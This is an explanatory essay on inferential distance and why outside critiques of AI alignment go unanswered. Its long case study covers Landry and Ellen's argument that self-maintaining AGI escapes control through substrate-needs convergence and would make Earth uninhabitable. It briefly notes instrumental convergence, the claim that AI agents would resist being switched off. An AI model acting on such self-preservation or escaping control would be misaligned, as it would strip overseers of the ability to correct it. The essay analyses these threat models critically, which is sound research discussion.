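# Why outside criticism of AI alignment research often goes unanswered: inferential distance and norms of engagement

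## Inferential distance and the cost of reading a long argument

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers or users intend. Researchers work on it at the companies that build the largest models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes. They publish papers, but much of the argument over premises and plans takes place on three linked discussion sites, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum. Readers there vote on posts, and the votes, called karma, affect what other readers see. Some discussion happens where outsiders are unlikely to look. In *No, You Need to Write Clearer*, Nicholas Kross (2023) suggested chat servers and short informal posts to alignment researchers who wanted quick comments on a new idea.

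Outsiders have criticized AI alignment research for most of the field's existence, often at great length. These critics, who include machine learning professors, ethicists and people with no affiliation, do not belong to the main community of alignment researchers or do not share its vocabulary and starting assumptions. Some of them got uptake, meaning readers who could restate the critique, answer it, or change something because of it, while others got a few votes and no reply.

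A critique that gets no reply may be wrong in a way that an experienced reader spots within a minute. It may also be right but written in terms that nobody who opened it could follow, or perhaps nobody with the right background had a free week to work through it. These cases look the same to the critic, and a bystander can seldom tell them apart either.

### Missing steps

Part of the trouble is inferential distance, the number of concepts and steps a listener must learn before an argument's conclusion can make sense. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007). Yudkowsky was one of the founders of alignment research, though the essay is about explanation in general. The standard example, in LessWrong's reference entry on the term, is evolution. A physicist who had never heard of the theory could follow the evidence quickly, because a physicist already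 knows what counts as evidence and why simple explanations deserve preference. Someone with no scientific background would have to learn those things first, and one short conversation would probably not be enough.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a biologist who defends evolution by calling it the simplest explanation. That phrase carries enormous weight with a physicist, who knows the history of science from Newton to Einstein. Other people find it mildly interesting and wonder why the biologist treats it as decisive. They conclude that the biologist is arrogant, and the biologist concludes that they are idiots, because both mistake a gap in shared background for a flaw in the other. Yudkowsky thinks explainers usually err by going back one step when the listener needs two or more. Pointing out the gap does not help much, since a speaker who tells an audience that it is a dozen steps behind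 sounds condescending.

Yudkowsky's explanation for why people keep making this mistake is evolutionary. Early humans lived in bands of at most 200, without writing, and everyone in a band had much the same background knowledge. Someone who found an oasis had to say where it was, but not what an oasis is or why water is worth drinking. In that world a person who asserted something without visible support was lying or foolish, because no one had specialised knowledge that the rest of the band had never heard of. Yudkowsky offers no test of this conjecture, and the LessWrong entry presents it only as an explanation that some people have attempted. The error may well be real even if this explanation is wrong. A simpler explanation would do as well, which is that people find it hard to set aside what they know, and psychologists have run experiments on that.

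### How well speakers think they are doing

The illusion of transparency is a speaker's mistaken impression that their meaning is plain to the listener. Yudkowsky's *Illusion of Transparency* (2007) describes several experiments on it by the psychologist Boaz Keysar and colleagues. In one, people read that Mark had eaten at a restaurant on June's recommendation and left her a message calling the meal marvellous. Everyone read the same message, and June knew nothing else about the meal. Among readers who knew that the meal had been bad, 59 per cent thought June would take the message as sarcastic, compared with 3 per cent of those who knew that it had been good.

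In the best-known demonstration, from 1990, Stanford graduate student Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while a listener tried to name it. According to Temple Law's *Brain Lessons*, the tappers expected their listeners to get half the songs right, but the listeners got 3 out of 120. A tapper hears the tune in their head while tapping and forgets that the listener hears only knocks. Newton never published the study, so it became known through other people's citations.

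Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' Overestimation of Their Effectiveness*, ran a more careful test with ordinary sentences. According to the Chicago Maroon, their university's student newspaper, forty pairs of people, mostly undergraduates, worked through 16 ambiguous sentences. Twelve were grammatically ambiguous, such as "Angela killed the man with the gun", where either person might have the gun. The other four contained a word with two senses. The speaker knew which meaning to convey, read the sentence aloud, and turned away at once to avoid seeing the listener's reaction. The speaker then estimated whether the listener had understood.

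Speakers thought listeners had understood them 72 per cent of the time. The actual rate was 61 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two readings. Speakers believed they had been understood in 46 per cent of the cases where the listener had misunderstood, but believed they had been misunderstood in only 12 per cent of the cases where the listener had understood. A speaker who felt understood was therefore wrong about one time in four. The Chicago Maroon reversed the 46 per cent figure and reported that such speakers were wrong nearly half the time, which does not fit the other numbers. Another 37 people, who knew the intended meanings and listened to recordings, estimated the success rate at 56 per cent, so knowing the meaning was not enough to produce the overestimate. Keysar and Henly attribute the overestimate to the act of speaking.

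The experimenters told the speakers beforehand that the sentences were ambiguous. Schonwald reports in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information* that the speakers overrated themselves more on sentences with ambiguous grammar than on those with an ambiguous word. Henly's explanation was that people can see that tone of voice won't show which sense of "letter" they mean, but they trust their intonation to make ambiguous grammar clear. A writer who has worked hard on a paragraph may similarly trust that effort to have made it clear.

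Listeners are no better than speakers at judging whether a message got through. In Keysar and Henly's study, listeners were as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood, so their confidence gave the speaker little useful feedback. In a 2022 experiment by Lau and colleagues, quoted in Language Log's *Illusions of understanding*, Chinese listeners believed they had identified 85 per cent of a speaker's meanings, which was 41 percentage points too high. The speakers' estimates were 26 points too high.

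More recently, Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026), in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, tested whether partial familiarity helps. They played 12 sentences, in either Spanish or a dialect of Chinese, to 116 Italians who spoke neither language. The participants saw a translation of each sentence and chose among four things the speaker might have meant by it. Those who heard Spanish chose correctly 40 per cent of the time and thought they had done so 80 per cent of the time. Those who heard Chinese chose correctly 26 per cent of the time, which is about chance, and thought they had done so 54 per cent of the time. Hearing the more familiar language therefore raised accuracy by 14 percentage points and confidence by 26. A second study, with 296 Mandarin speakers, found the same pattern with the roles of the two languages reversed.

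Readers may be more likely to confidently misread a critique from a neighbouring field than one from a remote field, because neighbouring fields share words that they use differently. For example, machine-learning researchers and alignment researchers both use "goal" and "reward", but do not always mean the same things by them.

These experiments all tested short spoken utterances, not written arguments with many steps. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt ran seven large experiments on a related effect, in which people's own knowledge distorts their judgement of what someone else believes, and estimated it at less than half the size originally reported. So the direction of the error is fairly well established, but its size in a forum thread about AI is unknown.

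### Why length hurts

Even a well-written argument can lose most of its readers if it has many steps. Suppose the writing is good enough that a reader has a 95 per cent chance of grasping each step, and that anyone who misses a step cannot reach the conclusion. These chances multiply, so about 77 per cent of readers would reach the conclusion of a five-step argument, but only 36 per cent would reach the conclusion of a twenty-step one.

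| Chance of grasping each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

The multiplication assumes that understanding one step doesn't change a reader's chance of understanding another. This assumption often fails. If ten steps rest on the same unfamiliar concept, a reader who has the concept will probably follow all ten and a reader who lacks it will follow none, so more people reach the end than the product suggests. In the extreme case, 95 readers in 100 follow every step and the other five follow none, however long the argument is. Readers also go back, and a later example can correct an earlier misunderstanding. But they also get tired, so a constant 0.95 is probably too high for the last few steps.

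The structure of the argument also matters. Three separate five-step arguments for one conclusion have fifteen steps in total, but a reader needs to follow only one of the three arguments. Assuming independence again, the chance of following at least one is about 0.99.

The same arithmetic applies to whether an argument is sound. If an argument needs all twenty of its steps to be true, and each is 95 per cent likely to be, it has a 36 per cent chance of being sound, however well the reader understands it. It is therefore reasonable to be wary of long arguments, and equally so whether they come from alignment researchers or their critics.

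### Deciding what to read

Researchers see more text than they can read, so they use signs that are quick to check, such as style, credentials or a recommendation, to decide which arguments deserve a full reading.

Suppose a critique takes 20 hours to read carefully and has a 1 in 500 chance of being right. If it is right, finding this out would save 2,000 hours of misdirected work. The expected gain from reading it is 2,000 divided by 500, or 4 hours, which is less than the 20 it takes, so a sensible reader would skip it. If a trusted colleague's recommendation raises the chance to 1 in 50, the expected gain is 40 hours, twice the reading time, even though the critique is unchanged. Outside critics are the least likely to have their work recommended by someone the reader trusts.

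Even then, the calculation assumes that the reader will understand the text. If the critique has twenty steps and the reader has a 0.36 chance of following them all, the 40 hours fall to about 14, and reading it is no longer worth the time.

A good summary can partly replace a recommendation. Suppose a reader spends one hour on a summary, and then 20 more on the critique if it still looks promising. If correct critiques always look promising after the first hour and mistaken ones do one time in ten, the reader spends about 3 hours per critique on average. The expected gain is still 4 hours, so reading is worthwhile even without a recommendation. But if half of the correct critiques rely on concepts that can't be explained in an hour, and so look foolish, the gain drops to 2 hours and reading is no longer worthwhile. Much of the damage from inferential distance probably happens in that first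 hour, before anyone has examined the argument.

The calculation also ignores that one person gives up the 20 hours, while the 2,000 belong to the whole field. If reading outsiders' arguments is nobody's job, every researcher can reasonably wait for someone else to do it.

The signs that might show whether a long argument is worth reading are also weak. In Slate Star Codex's *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus*, Scott Alexander noticed that experts tend to oppose crackpots loudly but respond to serious contrarians with something closer to boredom. He counts among the serious contrarians people such as Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote about the dangers of superintelligent AI. When Alexander looked into AI risk around 2007, no established AI expert seemed seriously worried, but none had specifically concluded that there was nothing to worry about, because it was not their area. However,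 astronomers were also bored by the man behind Time Cube, a famously incoherent theory of the universe, as Alexander notes in the same essay. Experts' silence is thus weak evidence in both directions, and style has also become a weaker sign since AI systems began to write long, fluent submissions.

Readers who filter criticism strictly have an argument for it besides saving time. The EA Forum post *Focusing on bad criticism is dangerous to your epistemics* argues that very poor criticism is stressful and tempting to mock, and that spending time on it makes it harder to think properly about useful criticism.

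### Hearing the wrong argument

A reader who does begin a long argument may still answer something the critic never said. *Avoid the Counterargument Collapse*, a LessWrong post by a chemical engineer, describes one common way this happens. Most people believe that wide tyres grip the road better. Someone who remembers school physics replies that friction does not depend on the area of contact. A third person points out that softer rubber grips better and that manufacturers make soft tyres wide so that they last, so wide tyres do tend to grip better. The second person mistakes this more sophisticated argument for the popular belief, decides that the speaker has not understood friction, and stops listening.

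Readers can mistake an informed critic for a beginner partly because most people who raise the same objection are beginners. Most people who say that wide tyres grip better have never thought about the physics, and the rare speaker who understands it better than the listener sounds just like them. The same confusion can easily arise in alignment. A newcomer says that people can always switch a dangerous AI off. Researchers have a standard answer in instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. A critic who accepts this claim about agents but doubts that the systems people actually build are agents of that kind may sound like the newcomer to a busy researcher.

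Experience in arguing can make the problem worse. The blog post *The hazards of arguing against bad takes* compares a practised arguer to a chess player who recognises every opening. After years of hearing the same objections, the arguer has a reply ready for each. Few opponents get past these replies, and the arguer grows more confident even when wrong. Alignment researchers who have answered beginners for a decade are in this position, as are critics who have spent as long answering the researchers.

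The collapse can also happen mid-conversation, when one side mistakes a new point for an old one and explains its previous reply again. The engineer advises paraphrasing the other person's argument back to them whenever a discussion stalls. A critic writing for strangers cannot do that, but can state the standard rebuttal in terms its defenders would accept before saying what is wrong with it.

Readers can also misjudge inferential distance. A reader who lacks a concept usually does not notice, so when the argument seems to jump or a claim looks absurd, they mistake the gap in their own knowledge for a flaw in the text. Remmelt Ellen, whose own critique of alignment met this sort of reception, calls a related failing "presumptive listening."

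Readers who find an apparent gap in a textbook should suspect themselves first, since thousands of others have already checked it. The same advice goes too far for a critique by an unknown author. Suppose that a given reader would see a gap in 95 per cent of mistaken critiques, and also in 90 per cent of correct ones because the reader lacks the background. Finding a gap then lowers the chance that the critique is right only from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 530. The reader had little reason to believe the critique before and has little reason now, but the gap does not refute it. Asking the author about the gap would be far more informative, because a gap due to inferential distance closes when someone supplies the missing step.

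Critics can also abuse the idea of inferential distance. LessWrong's *Fully general counterargument* describes arguments that can discount any conclusion their user dislikes, such as accusing the other side of a bias. "You have not understood me yet" works the same way. A critic who gives that answer to every objection makes the critique impossible to test.

### Who should do the work

Under the principle of charity, readers should interpret an argument in its most reasonable sense before judging it. In disputes of this kind, the burden of proof concerns whether the critic must make the argument clear or the reader must work to understand it.

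The main argument for putting the burden of clarity on the critic is that one writer's extra effort can save many readers more time in total. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) compares learning a research field to climbing a mountain that each generation makes taller. It attributes much of the climb to research debt, the accumulated extra work caused by ideas that researchers explained badly. Its remedy is distillation, which the EA Forum post *Distillation and research debt* describes as taking a complex subject and making it easier to understand. Olah and Carter note that as a group of researchers grows, the effort of explaining an idea stays constant, while the total effort of understanding it rises with every new member. If 50 extra hours of a writer's time save 5 hours for each of 100 readers, the group gains 450 hours. The writer is also the only one who knows what the words were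 supposed to mean. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay on transparency quotes a rule from the economist Deirdre McCloskey: "If the reader says something is unclear, it is unclear."

That calculation assumes a hundred readers, but an unknown critic who spends 50 hours on polish may have only two. Kross, who wanted alignment researchers to spell out every step, later added a note to *No, You Need to Write Clearer* admitting that the post had not allowed for half-formed or fragile ideas. People may need to share such ideas before they can express them well. Outsiders also cannot easily tell which steps insiders already know.

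The case for putting the burden on the reader begins with research debt, which falls hardest on newcomers. When alignment researchers ask a critic to use their terms and know their past debates, they are asking the critic to work through debt that the researchers themselves created, much of it in years of forum posts. Claiming not to understand an argument can also be a tactic. Another commenter on the transparency essay describes academics who keep saying that they do not understand any argument outside their standard method. Alignment researchers also have an unusually strong reason to hear about their own mistakes, because they believe that mistakes about AI could be catastrophic.

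Reading charitably takes time, and an unclear argument takes longer to answer than a clear one because the respondent has to consider each thing the author might have meant and reply to all of them. A very charitable reader may also answer a better argument than the critic made, and then the critic can fairly say that nobody has replied.

If the triage estimates are roughly right, neither critics nor researchers should have to bridge the inferential distance alone. It is fair to ask critics to make the first hour of reading useful by stating their conclusion and most disputable step in terms the reader already knows. Researchers who reply in public should first be able to restate the critique in a form the critic would accept. Those who never reply have broken no obvious duty, as long as nobody treats their silence as a judgment on the critique.

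## Forrest Landry, Remmelt Ellen and the argument that AGI cannot be controlled

Forrest Landry, an engineer and philosopher, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would eventually kill everyone, however carefully people designed it. Many alignment researchers also fear extinction, but they see alignment as a hard problem that they may not solve in time, whereas Landry thinks it has no solution. If he is right, much of the field's work cannot succeed, and the only safe course is never to build AGI.

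The argument's main advocate is Remmelt Ellen, a co-founder of AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme in which newcomers work in teams on research projects. Ellen already belonged to the alignment community when he came across Landry's work. It baffled him at first, and when he later explained it to other readers, they found his explanations baffling.

### Substrate-needs convergence

Most people use "AGI" for a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Landry and Ellen use it more specifically for machinery that learns and can also maintain itself without human labour, so a critic who pictures a very clever chatbot has the wrong system in mind. A fully automated economy would qualify if machines ran its mines, chemical plants and chip factories as well as its offices. Ellen expects companies to create such an economy by replacing workers wherever machines are cheaper.

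Part of the argument is hard to dispute. Physical parts wear out, so machinery of this kind has to keep making replacements. The parts also change as the machinery learns new code and upgrades its hardware. Over decades, it becomes more like a changing population of components than a single machine.

Some of those components will happen to affect their surroundings in ways that keep them running or lead to more of them. These components become more common, and so do their effects. Landry calls the long-run result substrate-needs convergence. He claims that self-maintaining machinery will gradually change its surroundings towards the conditions required by its substrate, the physical material it is made of. Unlike instrumental convergence, in which an agent seeks resources because they would help it reach its goals, this process doesn't require any component to have a goal or any idea of what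 it is doing.

Ellen's example is *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that infects rats and reproduces in cats. Infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, so cats eat them and the parasite reaches its next host. A rat is far more capable than a single-celled parasite and still cannot stop this. Ellen thinks intelligent machinery would do no better against its own components. It would also have less reason to try, because many of the variants that spread would help the machinery and harm only people.

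Selection applies to anything that makes varied copies of itself, if some copies last better than others. Landry and Ellen therefore have good reason to expect some selection among the parts, but this argument doesn't show how strong that selection would be compared with deliberate design.

The argument also requires that the conditions machines need are bad for people. Ellen points out that human bodies run on continuous chemical reactions near room temperature, while hardware is more like rock, which stays inert in ordinary conditions and takes extreme heat to reshape. Making hardware also involves toxic chemicals and very dry, oxygen-poor conditions. But Ellen warns that temperature and pressure are misleading examples, since the machinery could measure and control both locally. He says the real danger comes from innumerable other conditions that it could not control. He asserts that these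 exist and would be lethal, but he doesn't identify them. When a reader asked whether the argument would apply to bioengineered creatures doing the same work, Ellen said it would not, or only to a limited extent, so the argument depends on the machinery being made of different material from living things.

Ellen argues that giving the machinery values that make it protect people from these effects would not be enough. He says any such method must work as a feedback loop, in which the machinery senses its surroundings, models them, predicts what will happen, compares the prediction with its values, and corrects course. Its sensors and computers can cover only a tiny share of the physical effects its parts have on the world, while selection can act on all of them. He thinks extra intelligence does not help, because it requires more components, and their possible interactions multiply faster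 than the capacity to track them. A thousand components form about half a million pairs, and ten thousand form about 50 million. Ellen believes the growth is faster still, because more than two parts can interact at once.

Landry concludes from this that the uncorrected effects would build up until the Earth was no longer habitable for humans, which he estimates would take less than 500 years. Ellen gives several reasons why this process would be much faster than biological evolution. For example, machines can copy code exactly, reuse functions that people have already built, and produce new hardware in months instead of decades. These are sensible reasons to expect a faster process, but they are not enough to derive 500 years or any other figure.

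The argument's weakest step is the inference from incomplete control to insufficient control. A thermostat tracks almost none of the physical events in a house, yet it keeps the house warm. Ellen recognizes the distinction and says the question is whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary. He argues that it doesn't, but mostly by showing how little control is possible.

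His argument also depends on how few harmful copies the control system can catch. Suppose a harmful variant of a component spreads 5 per cent faster than its rivals in each generation of replacement parts, and the control system removes a fraction *d* of the copies each time. The number of copies then changes by a factor of 1.05 × (1 − *d*) per generation, so the variant dies out if *d* is above about 4.8 per cent. The control system could therefore miss 19 copies in every 20 and still eliminate the variant. If it cannot recognise the variant at all, *d* is zero, and the variant becomes a million times more common in about 283 generations.

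Landry's argument therefore requires some variants to be both lethal and almost invisible to the control system. Ellen has a fair argument for why some would be invisible: the machinery keeps learning things its designers did not foresee, so old safeguards stop fitting. He says less about why those variants would be lethal. A part that slightly warms a warehouse may escape notice but kills nobody, while one that warms a continent is easy to detect. Ellen does argue that tiny effects can grow quickly in chaotic systems before anything corrects them, but this shows only that a disaster is possible, not that it is inevitable.

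### Rice's theorem and the bridge

Landry explained the argument to Jim Rutt, a former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, from March 2023, Landry relies on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. It shows that no algorithm can always decide correctly, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, such as never harming anyone. Landry compares the problem to receiving a message from aliens. We would like to know whether it is safe to read, but reading it to find out means taking the risk.

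Landry lists five things anyone would need to do to keep an AI system aligned: know its inputs, model its workings, predict its outputs, judge whether those outputs are acceptable, and block the ones that are not. He claims that nobody can do any of these to the standard that aviation regulators demand of aircraft.

Rutt objected that engineers cannot guarantee that a bridge will stay up either, because they cannot design for every earthquake or wind, but they reduce the risk until the bridge is safe enough to use. He saw this as an engineering problem to which Rice's theorem was not especially relevant. Landry answered that engineers have equations that predict a bridge's behaviour more and more accurately, while for AI there is no approximation to improve. In the general case, he said, we could not even establish that a system would be 10 per cent aligned for ten minutes.

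Rice's theorem does not support so strong a claim. It rules out any single method that works on every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs, especially ones designed to be easy to check. Ellen himself has cited formal verification, in which engineers prove that software or hardware behaves as specified, as an example of rigorous proof outside ordinary mathematics. To get from the theorem to his conclusion, Landry would have to show that self-maintaining AI must resemble the programs that nobody can analyse.

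Rutt then suggested that developers could test a language model by sending it a million prompts and studying the statistics of its replies. Landry agreed that this made sense as long as the inputs stayed independent of the outputs. But people publish what the models write, and developers train later models on it. Once outputs feed back into inputs, tests on past inputs may reveal little about future behaviour, and Landry argued that testers could not know in advance which features to measure. This argument is better than the one from Rice's theorem and does not depend on that theorem. Alignment researchers would recognise it as a version of their own worry that a system may behave differently in situations unlike its tests.

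### The three-hour call

Ellen first read a draft of Landry's argument at the suggestion of a mutual contact. He disliked its ambiguous prose and its author's confidence, and there seemed to be nothing to do if the conclusion was right. He also had research programmes to run, so he kept putting it aside. But some of the points stuck with him, and the contact, who had doubts too, encouraged him to summarise the argument for LessWrong.

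About five months after Ellen had read the draft, Landry called him late one evening and answered questions for three hours. Landry expected the call to prepare Ellen to convince other researchers, but Ellen replied that he first had to find out whether the argument made sense. Some of the answers made sense to him. Others sounded like a "word salad" of terms that Landry seemed to define circularly, and Landry dismissed many of his follow-up questions as side issues. Ellen felt as if a stranger were pushing him blindly down a narrow valley.

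After months of study, Ellen concluded that Landry's way of defining concepts was sensible and had only felt strange because it was new to him. He came to call his earlier habit presumptive listening, because he had heard an unfamiliar argument through concepts he already held and so missed the steps outside them. It is a listener's counterpart to the illusion of transparency, which is a speaker's mistake. Ellen's post links to Landry's own account of the call. According to Ellen, Landry had heard most of the common objections many times and disliked repeating himself to people who would not let go of their own models. That made Landry a practised arguer with an answer ready for everything, which has its own risks.

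Ellen was soon explaining the argument to other researchers, as Landry had explained it to him. He describes them as busy, impatient and disoriented, as he had been. He wrote seven summaries, and says that each needed a lot of one-to-one clarification before even a few people could follow it. Those few asked clarifying questions, paraphrased the argument back to him and listened with curiosity. He advised everyone else to be patient and preferably to spend months on it. The copy of this post on the EA Forum drew no comments.

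The account is honest and useful, but it comes from one person who ended up convinced. People who spend a month on an argument and reject it rarely write about the experience. Months of study can also make a mistaken system feel natural, especially if its terms support each other. Following the advice takes months of work before the reader has much evidence that the work is worthwhile.

A long exchange on LessWrong is better evidence for the practices, because the reader never agreed. Mitchell Porter, a regular commenter, read Ellen's fullest summary and replied that if the robots decided to turn the Earth into one big foundry, they could use the rest of the solar system instead. Ellen said that Porter had not quite followed the argument, in which nobody decides anything. A population of components could no more choose to leave the Earth than an invasive species could choose to leave Australia.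 Porter then restated the point as machines having incentives and motives to exploit the Earth. Ellen objected again, writing that small dinosaurs with hair-like growths on their front legs had no motive to turn them into feathers, and that he had chosen the word "needs" deliberately.

This is a clear example of presumptive listening. Alignment researchers have spent two decades thinking about what a powerful agent would want, so they hear "the machinery will converge on its needs" as a claim about wants. They respond by proposing to build an agent that wants something else.

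After several rounds, Porter wrote a summary that Ellen called a great paraphrase. He also accepted that pressure from the machines' physical needs was real, but he did not see why it had to prevail. It seemed to him that whether an intelligent system can manage its own evolution depends on the system and its world, and that some minds in some worlds would surely succeed. Ellen replied that selection works over a far larger space of effects than any control system can reach. Another reader told Ellen that Porter's comments had cleared up much of their confusion, but that the claim about selection overwhelming control seemed more asserted than proven.

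As Ellen said it would, the paraphrasing closed the gap in understanding for Porter and at least one onlooker, but both still doubted the same step. Inferential distance therefore explains their early confusion but not their final disagreement.

### "Crankery"

Most responses were much shorter and harsher. Landry splits sentences across many short lines so that readers can check each part, and one critic described the result as a poem. His main philosophical work is a 517-page book called *An Immanent Metaphysics*. Ellen has said that he often leaves out Landry's name at first, because people who search for it find someone who comes across as a spiritual hippie and assume Landry knows nothing about computing. Landry says he has written more than 900,000 lines of code and worked on large software systems for the US government.

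Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, commented on one of Landry's essays. The comment became widely known when Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, quoted it under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, an appeal for money that the camp's organisers posted in January 2024. Kwa quoted Christiano as saying that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery". Kwa himself was 90 per cent sure that the writing was obvious crankery. He added that one post had received −46 karma, and asked why Ellen kept sharing Landry's work. Kwa later edited the comment to say that he was not attacking Ellen's character. He worried that someone who helped to choose research projects might not be able to tell good research from bad.

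Christiano's sentence is a prediction of how scientists would react and does not identify a faulty step. Ellen called it somewhat hyperbolic. He said that Christiano had picked out a statement of the conclusion, misunderstood it, and dismissed the whole project, even though Landry and Ellen had written careful replies. Ellen later acknowledged that Christiano had written "probably", but still thought he should have added that he had read only a little and that other researchers might find the argument worth their time.

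Ellen asked Kwa to form his own judgement of Ellen's replies to Christiano. Kwa answered, "I have no idea because I don't understand it." He wrote that reading Landry's work might help, but that it was also difficult and at least 90 per cent likely to be worthless. This is a sensible way for a reader with little time to decide what to read. Ellen replied that even a 5 per cent chance of the argument being right would matter enormously, since the argument, if right, would show that the whole alignment effort was bound to fail. But Kwa had good reason to think that he would understand the argument no better after several days with the texts.

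Both sides also relied on other people's opinions, which could not settle whether selection defeats control. Kwa said he cited karma and Christiano to avoid relying on his own possibly biased judgement. Ellen complained about this use of social proof, but then cited a $170,000 grant that Landry had received from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a six-hour discussion of the argument between Landry and Anders Sandberg, a researcher known for work on humanity's long-term future.

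Ellen admitted that he should not have shared some of Landry's posts, because they were unpolished and guided readers poorly through the reasoning. The posts did lasting damage because many people judged the argument by them and had little reason to read the better summaries that came later.

Other commenters on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* defended the camp but not Landry. One former participant remembered Ellen posting "cranky technical stuff" during an earlier edition, but thought the programme had been fantastic anyway. Linda Linsefors, who ran the camp with Ellen, said she thought alignment was probably possible, though she wasn't sure. Because they disagreed, she and Ellen chose projects separately. She wrote that Ellen's reasons for thinking alignment impossible were complicated and that she was still trying to understand them. If a close colleague on good terms with Ellen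 had not fully understood the argument, hostility cannot be the only reason that strangers had not.

The camp survived that year and ran another edition, but the matter came up again when it next needed money. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that his main reason for not supporting the camp was that Ellen had "gone off the deep end". He had heard several people hesitate to take part because of Ellen. Linsefors replied that she would not have rejected any project Ellen had accepted. When Ellen asked for specifics, Habryka said that Ellen kept making incomprehensible arguments and stating wrong things with great confidence. He added that people had already spent many hours on detailed feedback, and that if this was not enough, nobody could ever judge anyone.

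Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher who had taken part in the camp, said in the same discussion that he liked and respected Ellen. He had debated the argument with Ellen and Landry in a shared document. He found it unconvincing, could not get Ellen to see why, and eventually stopped because continuing felt draining and pointless. Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, had not convinced Ellen either. Ellen replied that he had kept investigating Bushnaq's objections after Bushnaq left, and that calling an argument unconvincing does not explain what is wrong with it.

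Several capable people examined Landry's argument, some for hours, and most were unpersuaded. However, the written discussions contain many verdicts and only a handful of objections to particular steps, so a newcomer will find few refutations to check.

### Who has to make it clear

The most useful of the later exchanges took place on LessWrong in autumn 2024. It began with a sceptical commenter describing Landry's work as science-babble. After Ellen protested, the sceptic conceded that surface features could not prove that a text had no value, but held that anyone who claims to have shown a scientific fact must communicate it in a clear and standard way. The sceptic argued that pseudoscientists write something inscrutable that ends in a conclusion, then tell everyone who disputes it that they have misunderstood.

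The sceptic had scanned a 134-page version of Landry's metaphysics book and read about 50 pages of his articles. The book made no sense to the sceptic, and several of its statements sounded wrong. The sceptic found the articles reasonably coherent but oddly worded and far too confident. Landry also used words such as "proof", "theorem" and "axiom" in senses of his own. Readers expect a proof to be a chain of steps that any trained person can check, so they become suspicious when they find something else. Ellen said that he and Landry had stopped using the word "proof" for this reason and now wrote "formal reasoning" instead.

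Ellen's main reply was that no one should expect the reasoning to be familiar, because if it took only a few easy steps from what researchers already knew, someone in the field would have found it in the last 20 years. He has often compared Landry's situation with that of Kurt Gödel, who had to invent new methods to prove that mathematics contains truths its formal systems cannot derive.

This explains why a correct argument might look strange, but a mistaken one might too. The comparison with Gödel also partly works against Ellen. Gödel's methods were new, but he published in the ordinary language of mathematical logic, and other specialists could check his steps. John von Neumann understood the result's significance when he heard about it in 1930, and within weeks he had independently worked out a major consequence.

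Ellen then agreed that Landry's framework would take alignment researchers too long to work through, and that insisting they do so would have been a red flag. He thought someone had to translate the argument into terms that researchers accept, in a version short enough for busy people to finish but long enough to leave no gaps, and that one translator was probably not enough. He and the sceptic broadly agreed that readers did not have to study 517 pages of metaphysics, and disagreed mainly about how much to conclude before the argument was translated.

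A similar dispute concerns who has to prove their claims about AGI. One commenter argued that a well-aligned superintelligence would foresee substrate-needs convergence and prevent it, and that it could design a successor with error correction so good that copies would almost never become corrupted. Ellen answered that the burden of proof was on the commenter, because such machinery could kill everyone.

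That is fair if the question is whether to build AGI, since people who want to build something dangerous should show that it is safe. But Ellen also claims that nobody could ever make it safe, and he bears the burden of showing that. Porter made a related criticism, that Ellen weakened a valuable warning by presenting it as a demonstration of logical impossibility. Ellen replied that even practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development. If so, he could have defended that weaker claim from the start, and readers might have spent less time on the word "impossible".

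### Factories, sacred cows and space probes

The autumn sceptic then challenged the argument itself, starting with semiconductor factories. These are highly automated and things constantly go wrong in them, but failures do not accumulate until everyone inside is dead, because people and machines notice and correct them. The sceptic asked why failures in AGI should build up towards a lethal level.

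Ellen replied that factories are safe for people partly because they depend on people. If chip factories killed too many workers, people would refuse to work there, and the huge human economy that supplies the factories would stop doing so. This pressure keeps factories survivable for humans, even where nobody has identified the particular danger. Self-maintaining machinery would not depend on human workers, so the pressure would disappear, leaving only the machinery's own control systems.

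This is a good answer, and probably the most persuasive thing Ellen has written in defence of the argument. It explains, without special vocabulary, why the safety record of existing automation is weak evidence about AGI. But it shows only that one safeguard would be gone, and the sceptic had asked whether the remaining one would be enough.

The sceptic also compared the argument with one by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argues that competition will favour AI agents that put their own interests before those of humans. Landry and Ellen add that the winners would reshape the environment to suit silicon. But Hendrycks thinks people can resist the process by designing agents' motives carefully, limiting what agents can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation. The sceptic wrote that if such measures could give harmless systems an advantage, nobody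 could be 99 per cent confident of disaster. The sceptic added that respected scientists often get evolutionary arguments wrong.

Ellen replied by listing ways to extend Hendrycks's account: selection acts on physical components as well as on whole agents, new variants can connect with existing parts and repurpose them, and components can spread because of conditions that they need but do not represent as goals. These points explain why measures aimed at agents' motives might miss something. They do not rule out the sceptic's objection that institutions and engineering could make harmless components the fitter ones. Ellen agreed that evolutionary arguments are difficult and said that this was why they needed extra care. Landry wrote further answers in October 2024. Ellen later noted that the sceptic had not replied since the discussion turned to the actual argument.

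Porter had offered other counterexamples. Parents toilet-train children, he wrote, so why could designers not give a machine civilisation an instinct against polluting the Earth? He also argued that a more intelligent species can restrain itself collectively, since most Hindus have refused to eat cows for many centuries. Ellen answered that children depend on their parents and share their biology, and that cows need nearly the same environment as humans. He thought a few thousand years was too short to count, and that restraint among machines would have to be almost universal because a small group that defected could keep growing.

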